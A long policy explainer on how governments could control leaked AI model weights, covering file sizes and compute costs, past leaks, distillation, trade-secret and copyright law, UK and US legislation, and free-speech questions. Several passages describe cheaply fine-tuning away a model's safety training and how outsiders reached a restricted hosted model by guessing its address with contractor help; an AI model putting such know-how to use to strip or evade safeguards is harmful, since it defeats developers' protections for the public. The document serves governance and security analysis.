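# Controlling AI model weights by law and by chip: what governments could do after a leak, and what it would take

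## What model weights are and what it takes to run a leaked copy

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, puts text through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights (also called parameters) are the numbers it multiplies by. The layout of those calculations is the model's architecture. Researchers have published most of the common architectures, and a programmer can write one in a few hundred lines of code, but the weights take months of computing to produce. Someone who has both, and enough hardware, can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

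The developers of some of the most capable models keep the weights on their own servers, partly for commercial reasons and partly because the models could do harm, for instance by finding ways to break into other people's computers. If a copy leaks, the developer cannot recall it. A government could then forbid people to hold or share the copy, make websites and cloud companies remove it, restrict the computing power that runs it, or require chip makers to build limits into their chips. How well these measures can work depends a good deal on the size of the file and the cost of running the model, both of which are easy to estimate.

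Training starts from random weights. The developer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (an English word averages a little more than one token), measures how badly the model predicts each next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights are good enough to use. Using the trained model is called inference. The model takes a person's text, computes a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the same file can run on any number of machines indefinitely.

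Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller body of text. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights can use it to undo that training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) pointed out in comments to the US Commerce Department that researchers had already removed such safety training at minimal cost. MIRI favours tight limits on releasing weights, but this point is little disputed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy study from a Brussels think tank, adds that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for something else. It is prudent to assume that a leaked model will soon have no safeguards.

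Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Developers commonly keep weights at 16 bits each, and rounding them to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with a modest loss of quality. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, which requires many answers from the stronger model but no access to its weights.

### Four events that often go by the same name

Journalists and officials use "leak" and "theft" loosely, for events that leave a government in quite different positions.

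A developer may choose to publish its weights. Özcan and colleagues use "open-weight" only for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. They distinguish this from "open-source", which in the full sense would also require the training data and the code. Publication is as irreversible as a leak, but the developer chooses when to publish and can test the model first.

Leaked weights are files that have got out without the developer's consent. Once downloaded, they are technically no different from the weights of a published model. However, the law may treat a leaked copy as stolen, and there may be few copies in the first hours or days after the leak.

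Unauthorised hosted access means using a model over the internet without permission while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can read the logs, close the account and change the address. MIRI notes that a company can monitor the questions users put to a hosted model and the answers they get, but a person running a local copy can leave the monitoring out.

Distillation produces a new model with different weights, and often a different architecture, without copying the original file. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three US agencies accused six China-based firms in September 2026 of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has "model theft" in its title, but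 it summarises an allegation that the firms used large networks of accounts to extract capabilities from Claude. A rule that targets copies of a particular file would not cover a model made this way.

### The file and the machine that holds it

Take a model with one trillion parameters, a round figure for a large model, stored at 4 bits each:

10¹² parameters × 4 bits = 4 × 10¹² bits = 500 gigabytes (GB)

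A 500 GB reduced-precision copy of the weights fits on a portable drive that costs less than a phone. A data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second transfers it in just under seven minutes, and a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes about eleven hours. The 16-bit original, at 2,000 GB, would take 27 minutes over the data-centre connection.

Running the model takes more specialised equipment. The weights have to be held in fast memory attached to the processors that do the arithmetic, which are nearly always graphics processing units (GPUs). Data centres usually install GPUs in servers of eight. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing, lists the memory of Nvidia's main server GPUs and their median rents for August 2026, which come from an index of posted prices at 69 providers. The figures for eight GPUs are the single-GPU figures multiplied by eight.

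| GPU | Memory of one | Memory of eight | Rent of one, per hour | Rent of eight, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | $3.38 | $27 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | $4.47 | $36 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 1,536 GB | $6.22 | $50 |

The 16-bit version needs two B200 servers, but quantisation lets the model run on one server. The 8-bit version needs an H200 server, and the 4-bit version fits in one server of the oldest type, with 140 GB to spare for the intermediate results that the model keeps for each conversation.

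Rents vary with the seller. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 per GPU-hour for actual deals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. The consultancy IntuitionLabs found prices of $6.88 to $14.24 at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in September. At these rates, an eight-GPU server rents for about $22 to $114 an hour. At the August median, an H100 server costs just under $20,000 a month.

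The price of buying an eight-GPU server is harder to pin down. IntuitionLabs cites estimates of $3 million to $4 million, and another of about $5 million, for a full rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer GB300 GPUs. That works out to roughly $330,000 to $560,000 for eight GPUs. This is only a rough guide, since a rack includes networking that a single server doesn't need, and older GPUs should sell for less. Still, a mid-sized company, a university department or a well-funded criminal group could afford to buy a server, and almost anyone with a credit card could afford to rent one.

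### Training compared with running

Engineers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Two rules of thumb cover most of what a policymaker needs:

Training: FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference: FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

Running a model takes two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training does the same, then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight contributed to the error. That backward pass takes about four more operations per weight, which brings the total for training to about six per weight for each token.

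If the developer trained the trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, training took 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and 40% of that is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. At that rate, the run needs about 83 million GPU-hours, which is about 35,000 GPUs for 100 days, or one eight-GPU server for nearly 1,200 years. It would cost about $280 million at the August rent.

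An answer of 1,000 tokens, perhaps 750 words, takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The training run took 60 billion times as much computation. The number of parameters cancels out of this ratio, so it is the same for small and large models trained on the same amount of text. An agent working through a long task may use a million tokens where a chatbot uses a thousand, but training still takes 60 million times as much computation as the agent's task.

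When one person runs a model alone, the speed of reading memory is usually the limit, rather than arithmetic. The GPUs must read the weights from memory to produce each token. Eight H100s can read 500 GB about fifty times a second, so they can produce about fifty tokens a second. Many users can share each reading, so a busy server could approach 1,600 tokens a second before arithmetic became the limit. Many large models also use only a small share of their weights for any one token. This reduces the computation (the parameters in both formulas are then only the ones in use), but the whole file must still fit in memory, so memory is the first hurdle for someone with a stolen copy.

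Fine-tuning requires an amount of computation much closer to that of inference than to that of training. Fine-tuning on ten million tokens of new text would take 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is one two-millionth of the original training run and about five hours of arithmetic on the same server. Adjusting every weight would need more memory than the server has, so people with modest hardware generally freeze the original weights and train a small added set.

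A holder who wanted to run 10,000 agents at once, each producing fifty tokens a second, would need more than 300 such servers, or about 2,500 GPUs. That much hardware would require a data centre, which involves a landlord and an electricity bill. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a single user, but a government has a better chance of noticing a large operation.

### Leaks so far

The best-known leak is of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. In February 2023 Meta began offering the weights on request to approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. About a week later, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted them as a torrent, which people download in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023), the torrent contained the versions with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters.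 By the arithmetic above, the larger version takes 130 GB at 16 bits but only 33 GB at 4 bits, which fits easily on a single H100. At 4 bits the smaller version takes 3.5 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Early in 2024 the French developer Mistral also had a leak. According to MIRI, someone anonymously posted a link to the weights, again on 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access and described the file as a quantised version of an old model. The leak didn't require breaking into Mistral's servers, and the LLaMA copy also seems to have come from someone with approved access. Both cases fit MIRI's general point that each additional party with a legitimate copy can pass it on and is another target for thieves.

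The incidents that have drawn the most attention since then have not involved weights. That is not strong evidence that no weights have been taken since, because leaks on 4chan are public by design, while an intelligence service that copied a model would have good reason to hide it.

The case people most often call a leak concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A dozen named companies and organisations, including Anthropic, and around 40 others could use it for defensive work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement.

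According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, and an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped. Members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access affected its core systems or went beyond that environment. Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) traces the guess to information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training work.

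Despite that headline, neither article describes anyone copying the weights. The group was using a hosted model, so Anthropic could still end the access by closing the route, which Meta could no longer do once the torrent was up. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argued that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already. He was guessing at how many others had access, which has no direct bearing on whether the weights were safe.

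Two further incidents at Anthropic in 2026 show that a breach can expose a company's code and internal systems without reaching the weights. In March, according to the OECD's summary, Anthropic released 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. The tool is built around the model, and its code cannot run the model without access to the weights. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Washington Post reporting, describes how a security start-up called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in October. It took under twelve hours, using AI agents and a flaw in another vendor's business software. The researchers saw salary data and internal chat about advanced models. Anthropic said that they had first spent several days failing to break into its own software, and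 that they never reached model weights. Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the finding was. In both this case and the Mythos one, access came through a supplier.

### Where a rule can act

Proposals to control a leaked model through hardware rely on standard security engineering. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. The chip's maker normally attaches a digital signature to it by computing a short fingerprint of the file and transforming that fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file came from the maker and that nobody has altered it. A root of trust is the part of the chip on which all later checks depend, typically a small piece of unchangeable code and a key that the manufacturer builds into the silicon. It checks the first piece of firmware before letting it run, that piece checks the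 next, and so on. Attestation lets a distant computer check the chip too. The chip uses its own secret key to sign a report of what it is and what software it has loaded, and the distant computer compares the report with the maker's records. All of these checks fail if someone extracts the keys or finds a flaw in the checking code. Trusted execution environments, protected areas that even a machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, build on the same parts.

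Governments can apply rules at five points between a leak and the use of the leaked model. First, they can punish people for keeping, sharing or running a copy, though a 500 GB file on a drive in a drawer gives no outward sign that it exists. Second, they can regulate the websites that distribute copies. Hugging Face, the main repository, carries more than 200,000 text-generating models by Özcan and colleagues' count and can delete a file on request, but a torrent has no central host that could do the same. Third, they can regulate the cloud companies that rent out the servers most people would need. These companies know who pays the bill, but not always what the customer is running. Fourth, they can regulate the owners of large stocks of computing power, who are few and whose buildings are hard to hide, but this would miss someone who owns a single server. Finally, they can regulate chips,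 which every copy needs in order to run, but most of the chips that could run one today were made without built-in limits.

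## Laws against holding, sharing or using weights

The United States has no law specifically against holding a leaked AI model. A prosecutor or developer would have to use laws that Congress wrote to deal with hackers, industrial spies and people who copy books and films. These laws work well against the person who takes the weights but less well against people who receive the file later, and they may hardly work at all once thousands of strangers have it.

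### The thief and the first publisher

The main federal computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. An outsider who breaks into a developer's servers and copies the weights clearly commits this crime. The maximum sentence for a first offence is five years if the information is worth more than $5,000, as the weights of any large model would be.

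The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is harder to apply to insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not violated the act, because it covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse information they were entitled to obtain. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both seem to have started with someone who had approved access, so the act might not have applied to either leaker.

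Trade-secret law largely fills this gap. Under federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Unpublished weights easily meet this definition. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 sets a maximum of ten years in prison for stealing or passing on a trade secret, and fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences. Ding's job gave him access to the confidential files he copied, which were about Google's AI chips and data centres.

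Laws on stolen goods are less useful. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had uploaded Goldman Sachs's trading code to an outside server. One of its reasons was that a purely digital file did not count as "goods" under the National Stolen Property Act.

The person who first publishes the weights may not be the thief. Computer-crime law probably does not apply to a publisher who had no part in the break-in, but the Economic Espionage Act also covers anyone who receives or possesses a trade secret knowing that it was stolen. The Act is therefore the closest US law comes to banning possession of leaked weights. However, the prosecutor must normally prove that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and meant or knew that this would harm the owner. A person who posts the weights for notoriety could deny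 meaning to benefit anyone economically, and the prosecutor could answer that giving away an expensive model benefits everyone who uses it.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the developer sue without proving any of this. But the developer would first have to identify an anonymous poster, who could not repay even a small part of the $280 million that computing for a training run cost.

### Downloaders and companies that build on the copy

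Someone who downloads the weights from a torrent does not access the developer's computers, so computer-crime law does not apply. Trade-secret law may apply, depending on whether the weights are still secret.

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs and appeared on the internet in 1999. The industry's licensing body said that the program contained its trade secrets and sued Andrew Bunner and many others who had reposted it. In 2004 a California appeals court ruled for Bunner because so many people had copies by the time the licensing body asked for a court order that the information was probably no longer secret. The court also reasoned that an order against one more website would have achieved little. It added that information posted briefly or in an obscure place could still be secret if competitors had not learned of it.

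A developer therefore has a reasonable case in the first hours after a leak, while few people have a complete copy. In extraordinary circumstances, the Defend Trade Secrets Act allows a court to stop a secret from spreading by ordering the seizure of property without warning its holder. Such an order could work against a known person with a known server, but it would do little against a torrent with users in forty countries.

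After mass publication, the developer could still argue that downloading stolen weights is not a "proper means" of discovering them, or that nobody really knows a trillion numbers. Neither argument looks strong. Even if the first is correct, a trade secret must also not be generally known. As for the second, a competitor can use the weights without understanding them. Courts have not settled the question for AI models, but the weights would probably lose their trade secret status. Details that the file does not reveal, such as the training data, could remain secret.

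A company that builds a product on the copy is a better target, because it is easy to find, has assets, and has lawyers who would probably know about the leak. If the company acquired the weights while they were still secret, and knew or had reason to know that someone had stolen them, the developer can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the use. Later publication would not excuse the earlier conduct. Criminal fines for organisations can reach $5 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater, and that value includes the development costs the company avoided. For the trillion-parameter model, three times the computing cost alone is $840 million.

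A company that waited until the file was widely available could use Bunner's defence. A foreign company could do the same, or ignore a judgment against it if it had no assets in the United States.

### Whether weights have an author

Copyright would be the most useful of the three bodies of law if it applied to weights. The owner would not have to prove that the weights were secret or that the downloader knew where they came from. Downloading the file makes a copy, and so does loading it into a server's memory, so both the hobbyist and the company would infringe.

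US copyright may not protect model weights, because it covers only original works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a machine cannot be the author of a picture. A developer's staff choose the training data, the architecture and the settings of the training run, but the training algorithm sets each weight, so nobody expresses anything through a weight's exact value.

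Developers can reply that copyright protects the machine-readable version of a program, even though another program automatically translates it from what the programmer wrote. Weights differ because they are not a translation of anything. Developers can also reply that choosing the training data takes creative judgement. That may well give them rights in the collection, but the weights no longer contain the collection in a recognisable form. US copyright probably does not cover weights, though no US court seems to have decided the point.

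British law is more favourable to developers. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it, which describes an AI developer quite well. But the work must still be original, and the government has consulted on repealing the rule. Even where copyright exists, merely keeping a copy at home is not infringement in either country. Developers can still send websites removal notices, although no court has tested the copyright claim behind them.

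### Britain's ban on possessing certain models

The closest existing law to a ban on holding a model is section 72 of the United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. This section makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a child sexual abuse image generator, and sections 73 and 74 do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The ban applies to any "thing" that someone has "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers weights on a laptop as well as a website that offers access to them.

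The government wanted the offence because the law already banned the images but not the models. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take ordinary image models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, discovered one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

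The offence does not yet seem to be in force. Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State set the starting date in England and Wales, and the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities set their own. In late August, the official text still marked all three sections as prospective. In November, the Ministry of Justice announced the start of four other sections, listed in Powell's *MOJ circular*, but not section 72.

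Parliament did not extend the ban on possession to every harmful image tool. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a related offence of making, adapting or supplying "nudification tools", which produce fake nude pictures of real people, but does not mention possessing them. Police already have Home Office guidance on this offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

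The law can define these models by their purpose because someone has specialised them for it. A model's training images, its file name and the forum where it is for sale will usually show that purpose. The definition also protects ordinary developers, and the factsheet says the offence will not criminalise them.

A leaked general-purpose model has no such purpose. Its developer made it to write code, answer questions and do office work, and it can help plan a cyberattack for much the same reasons it can help prevent one. Under the British wording, it would not be a hacking tool. If Parliament changed "made or adapted for" to "capable of", the ban would cover many models that people can lawfully download today. The leaked copy is also identical to the one the developer lawfully keeps. It is objectionable because of how it got out, which a definition based on purpose does not cover.

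Such a definition could still catch some of what people do with a leaked model. A model fine-tuned on ransomware, for example, would have a fairly clear purpose. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 already forbids making or adapting a program or data with the intention that someone use it for hacking. Removing a model's safety training is a more doubtful case, because it adapts the model to obey any request.

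### What an offence for leaked weights would need

A legislature that wanted to ban possession of a leaked model would first have to define which files the ban covers. The simplest way is to list the model's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file. This identifies exact copies reliably, but altering one weight out of a trillion changes the fingerprint, and quantisation alters nearly every weight.

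A better definition would cover the listed model and anything derived from it. Investigators could test whether a model was derived from a listed one by comparing the two sets of weights. Independently trained models should have weights with a correlation close to zero. With a trillion weights, chance would produce a correlation of about 1/√10¹², or one in a million. Rounding a copy's weights to 4 bits typically leaves their correlation with the original above 0.99, and light fine-tuning changes most weights very little. A holder could disguise a copy by reordering its internal units, which doesn't change its answers, but an expert could usually match the units to those in the original.

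The law would also need a threshold for people who blend a leaked model with a lawful one. Comparing weights would miss a model distilled from the leaked copy. The legislature could extend the ban to distilled models, but prosecutors would need other evidence, such as training records.

A ban based on capability would avoid the problem of ancestry. It might cover any model that scores above a set level on a test of hacking skill. But the score depends on the instructions and software tools the tester gives the model, and the ban would also cover published models that are just as capable.

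The law must also specify what the holder has to know. Under the British offence, defendants who claim ignorance must prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what they had. There is a separate defence for people who received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Putting the burden of proof on the defendant is defensible for models built to produce abuse images, but it would be harsh for general-purpose ones. A student might download a fine-tuned model under a new name, from a reputable website, with no sign that it was derived from a stolen model.

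It would be fairer to make prosecutors prove that the defendant knew the weights were leaked. A public register of leaked models would make this easier to prove, and a grace period after each listing would give people time to delete their copies. The register would also draw attention to each leak, but that would probably matter little after a day or two of news coverage.

Exemptions need to be ready in advance. The developer and its licensed customers may lawfully hold the same file that leaked. Police need it for comparison, safety researchers need to find out what it can do, and people who defend computer networks may need to run it to see what attackers can now do. Britain's law on child abuse images shows the danger of leaving exemptions until later. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government announcement, explains that criminal liability for creating the images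 had prevented developers from testing whether their own models would produce them.

The 2026 act contains defences for crime prevention, the intelligence services and the communications regulator, Ofcom. It also lets ministers authorise other organisations to hold the banned models for purposes such as testing. Internet companies that only carry the data are exempt, as are hosts that did not know what a user had stored and remove it promptly once they find out. A leaked model could spread faster than ministers could authorise researchers one at a time, so a standing permission for approved laboratories would be more useful.

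Penalties matter less than the chance of detection. Police are unlikely to find a drive in a drawer, however long the maximum sentence. Prison terms make more sense for people who knowingly supply the model or sell access to it, with fines and compulsory deletion for individuals who only keep it. When a company commits the offence, Britain also makes its directors personally liable if they consented to it or connived at it. The US Federal Trade Commission has already used deletion as a remedy. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models built with users' pictures.

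An offence of this kind would mainly affect organisations with something to lose, such as universities, cloud companies and most businesses, which would delete the weights on legal advice. That would noticeably reduce open use of the model, but foreign intelligence services and criminal groups would keep using it. In the United States, the offence would also have to survive a free-speech challenge.

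### Proposals in Congress

American lawmakers have concentrated on China rather than on leaks. The broadest proposal is Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that rivalled leading American ones. It would forbid people in the United States to import AI technology developed in China or export their own to China, and would bar joint research and investment. Downloading a Chinese model's weights would plausibly count as importing, which would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

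Congress has not passed the bill. It would define the banned technology by where it was developed, which is easier to establish than its purpose but has little to do with how dangerous it is. The import ban would cover a small Chinese translation model but not an American model that leaked within the United States. If a Chinese company fine-tuned the leaked American model and published the result, that version might count as Chinese.

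The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 8283, is narrower and has advanced further. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*), with amendments and by a vote of 43 to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

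The bill is a response to distillation. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies using it to extract capabilities from American models. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing computer-crime and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against state-affiliated extraction on an industrial scale. It supports a new law but recommends changing the bill to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

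As introduced, H.R. 8283 targets "model extraction attacks", meaning the use of a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have got around access controls, used false credentials or broken terms of service that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the questions, or from coordinated use of many accounts. The bill would also cover foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to users whom the developer has excluded because of their location.

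The Secretary of State would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish a list of them. The President could then freeze their assets in the United States and prohibit Americans from dealing with them. A committee would vote on whether to restrict American exports to any attackers identified after that first assessment.

The bill applies only to foreigners, so it would cover any foreign company that carries out an attack, including one in France or South Korea, but not an American company that did the same. It does not make it an offence to possess the distilled model. Sanctions might make it risky for Americans to deal with the company that built the model, but it is unclear whether they would stop anyone from downloading weights that the company gives away, since US sanctions law exempts many informational materials.

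The bill only loosely covers theft of the weights themselves. Its opening statement of policy mentions the acquisition of weights, but its definition of an attack refers to "querying", which means putting questions to a model. That definition would not clearly cover a spy who copied the file from a server. The bill treats a model as closed unless its owner has willingly shared the weights, so a leak alone should not remove a model from the bill's protection.

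According to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), a related Senate bill would give American developers a legal defence if they cooperate in good faith against risks such as theft and distillation. The bill would not prohibit anything. Developers already have some legal protection when they exchange information about cyberattacks, but they worry about coordinating with competitors on threats to their models. After a leak, the new defence could help them warn one another about the thief's method.

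Two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, are investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes part of a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, in which the chairmen acknowledged that such models can be cheaper, capable and easier to customise.

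Their report followed in November. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairmen want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as alternatives. The recommendation has no legal force, but if Congress or the government adopted it, it would bind contractors and infrastructure operators. Everyone else could still use the models.

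Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'* describes an earlier House report that suggested stopping federal agencies and contractors from procuring Chinese models. *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (Baksh and Friedman, 2025) reports on a bill that would bar federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries.

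A contracting rule is more modest than a general ban but easier to enforce. The government can require each contractor to certify which models it uses, and it can inspect the contractor's systems and cancel the contract if the certification is false. It could use the same method for a leaked American model, without having to prove theft or create a new crime.

### State duties to protect weights

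California, New York and Illinois regulate the developer instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. The trillion-parameter example, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, would just exceed the compute threshold. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum security standard, but the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow its own framework.

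New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a developer actually takes the security measures it has published.

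These laws put no duty on people who later obtain the weights. They could still help a developer in court, because a record of following a published security plan is good evidence of the "reasonable measures" that trade-secret law requires. They are less reliable for bringing thefts to light. In California, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer could have its best model stolen and not have to report it under that law.

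## Whether weights are protected as speech

An American ban on sharing leaked weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". No US court seems to have decided whether weights are speech. The closest cases concern encryption software, DVD copying, plastic guns, the hydrogen bomb and an illegally recorded phone call. On balance they favour the government, provided the rule targets what a model can do and not the views it expresses.

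### The tests a court would apply

A judge would first ask whether the First Amendment covers sharing weights. Many activities convey information but don't legally count as speech. If sharing weights is one of them, the government needs only a rational reason to restrict it, and almost any safety rule would pass.

If the First Amendment covers weights, the judge must decide whether the rule is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based rule singles out particular subjects or messages. It must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most such rules fail. A content-neutral rule restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its subject or message. It faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the interest be important and that the rule not restrict much more speech than necessary.

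A ban on sharing models listed as stolen would be content-neutral, since it would apply regardless of what the models write. Rules about dangerous capabilities are harder to classify, because some tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer, while others measure the text it will write, such as an explanation of how to grow a pathogen.

In *Governing AI R&D*, a paper on the litigation risks of AI regulation, Mark and Scher (2025) accept that a court might apply strict scrutiny to rules about text, but they think the government could still win. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups. But *Holder* concerned help that people gave directly to those groups, which is not much like posting a model for anyone to download, and the Court stressed that people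 remained free to speak independently.

Judges are most hostile to prior restraints, which stop publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. A licensing system is also a prior restraint, but courts will accept one with certain procedural safeguards.

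### What courts have decided about code

Several regional federal appeals courts have considered whether code is speech, and they do not fully agree. Each court's rulings bind only the lower courts in its own group of states.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a licence. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled for him in 1999. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and software translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court held that cryptographers' source code was expressive because they used it to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. It took no position on object code because the case contained no evidence that anyone used it expressively. The court then withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never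 took place, so the opinion is not binding. But Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, notes that other courts have cited it widely.

Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption code that showed how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It also held that courts should apply intermediate scrutiny to account for what code does, and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

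*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, the DVD-unlocking program in Andrew Bunner's trade-secret case. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted its source code and object code. The Second Circuit held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, but that the First Amendment covers code in either form when one programmer shows it to another, because a person can learn from it. The court still upheld an order that stopped Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to other copies. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress had banned tools for breaking copy protection based on what they do.

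The gun cases involve Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making firearms on 3D printers. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the export rules keeping the files offline, without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that if the company published them and later lost its case, they would stay online almost permanently. The same is true of weights. The federal government settled in 2018. New Jersey then made it a crime to give code for 3D-printing guns to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer.

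The company's challenge to the New Jersey law failed in the Third Circuit in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) agreed that code can be speech, but held that anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of it communicates ideas. Judges should look at the code's form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys, if anything. Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use.

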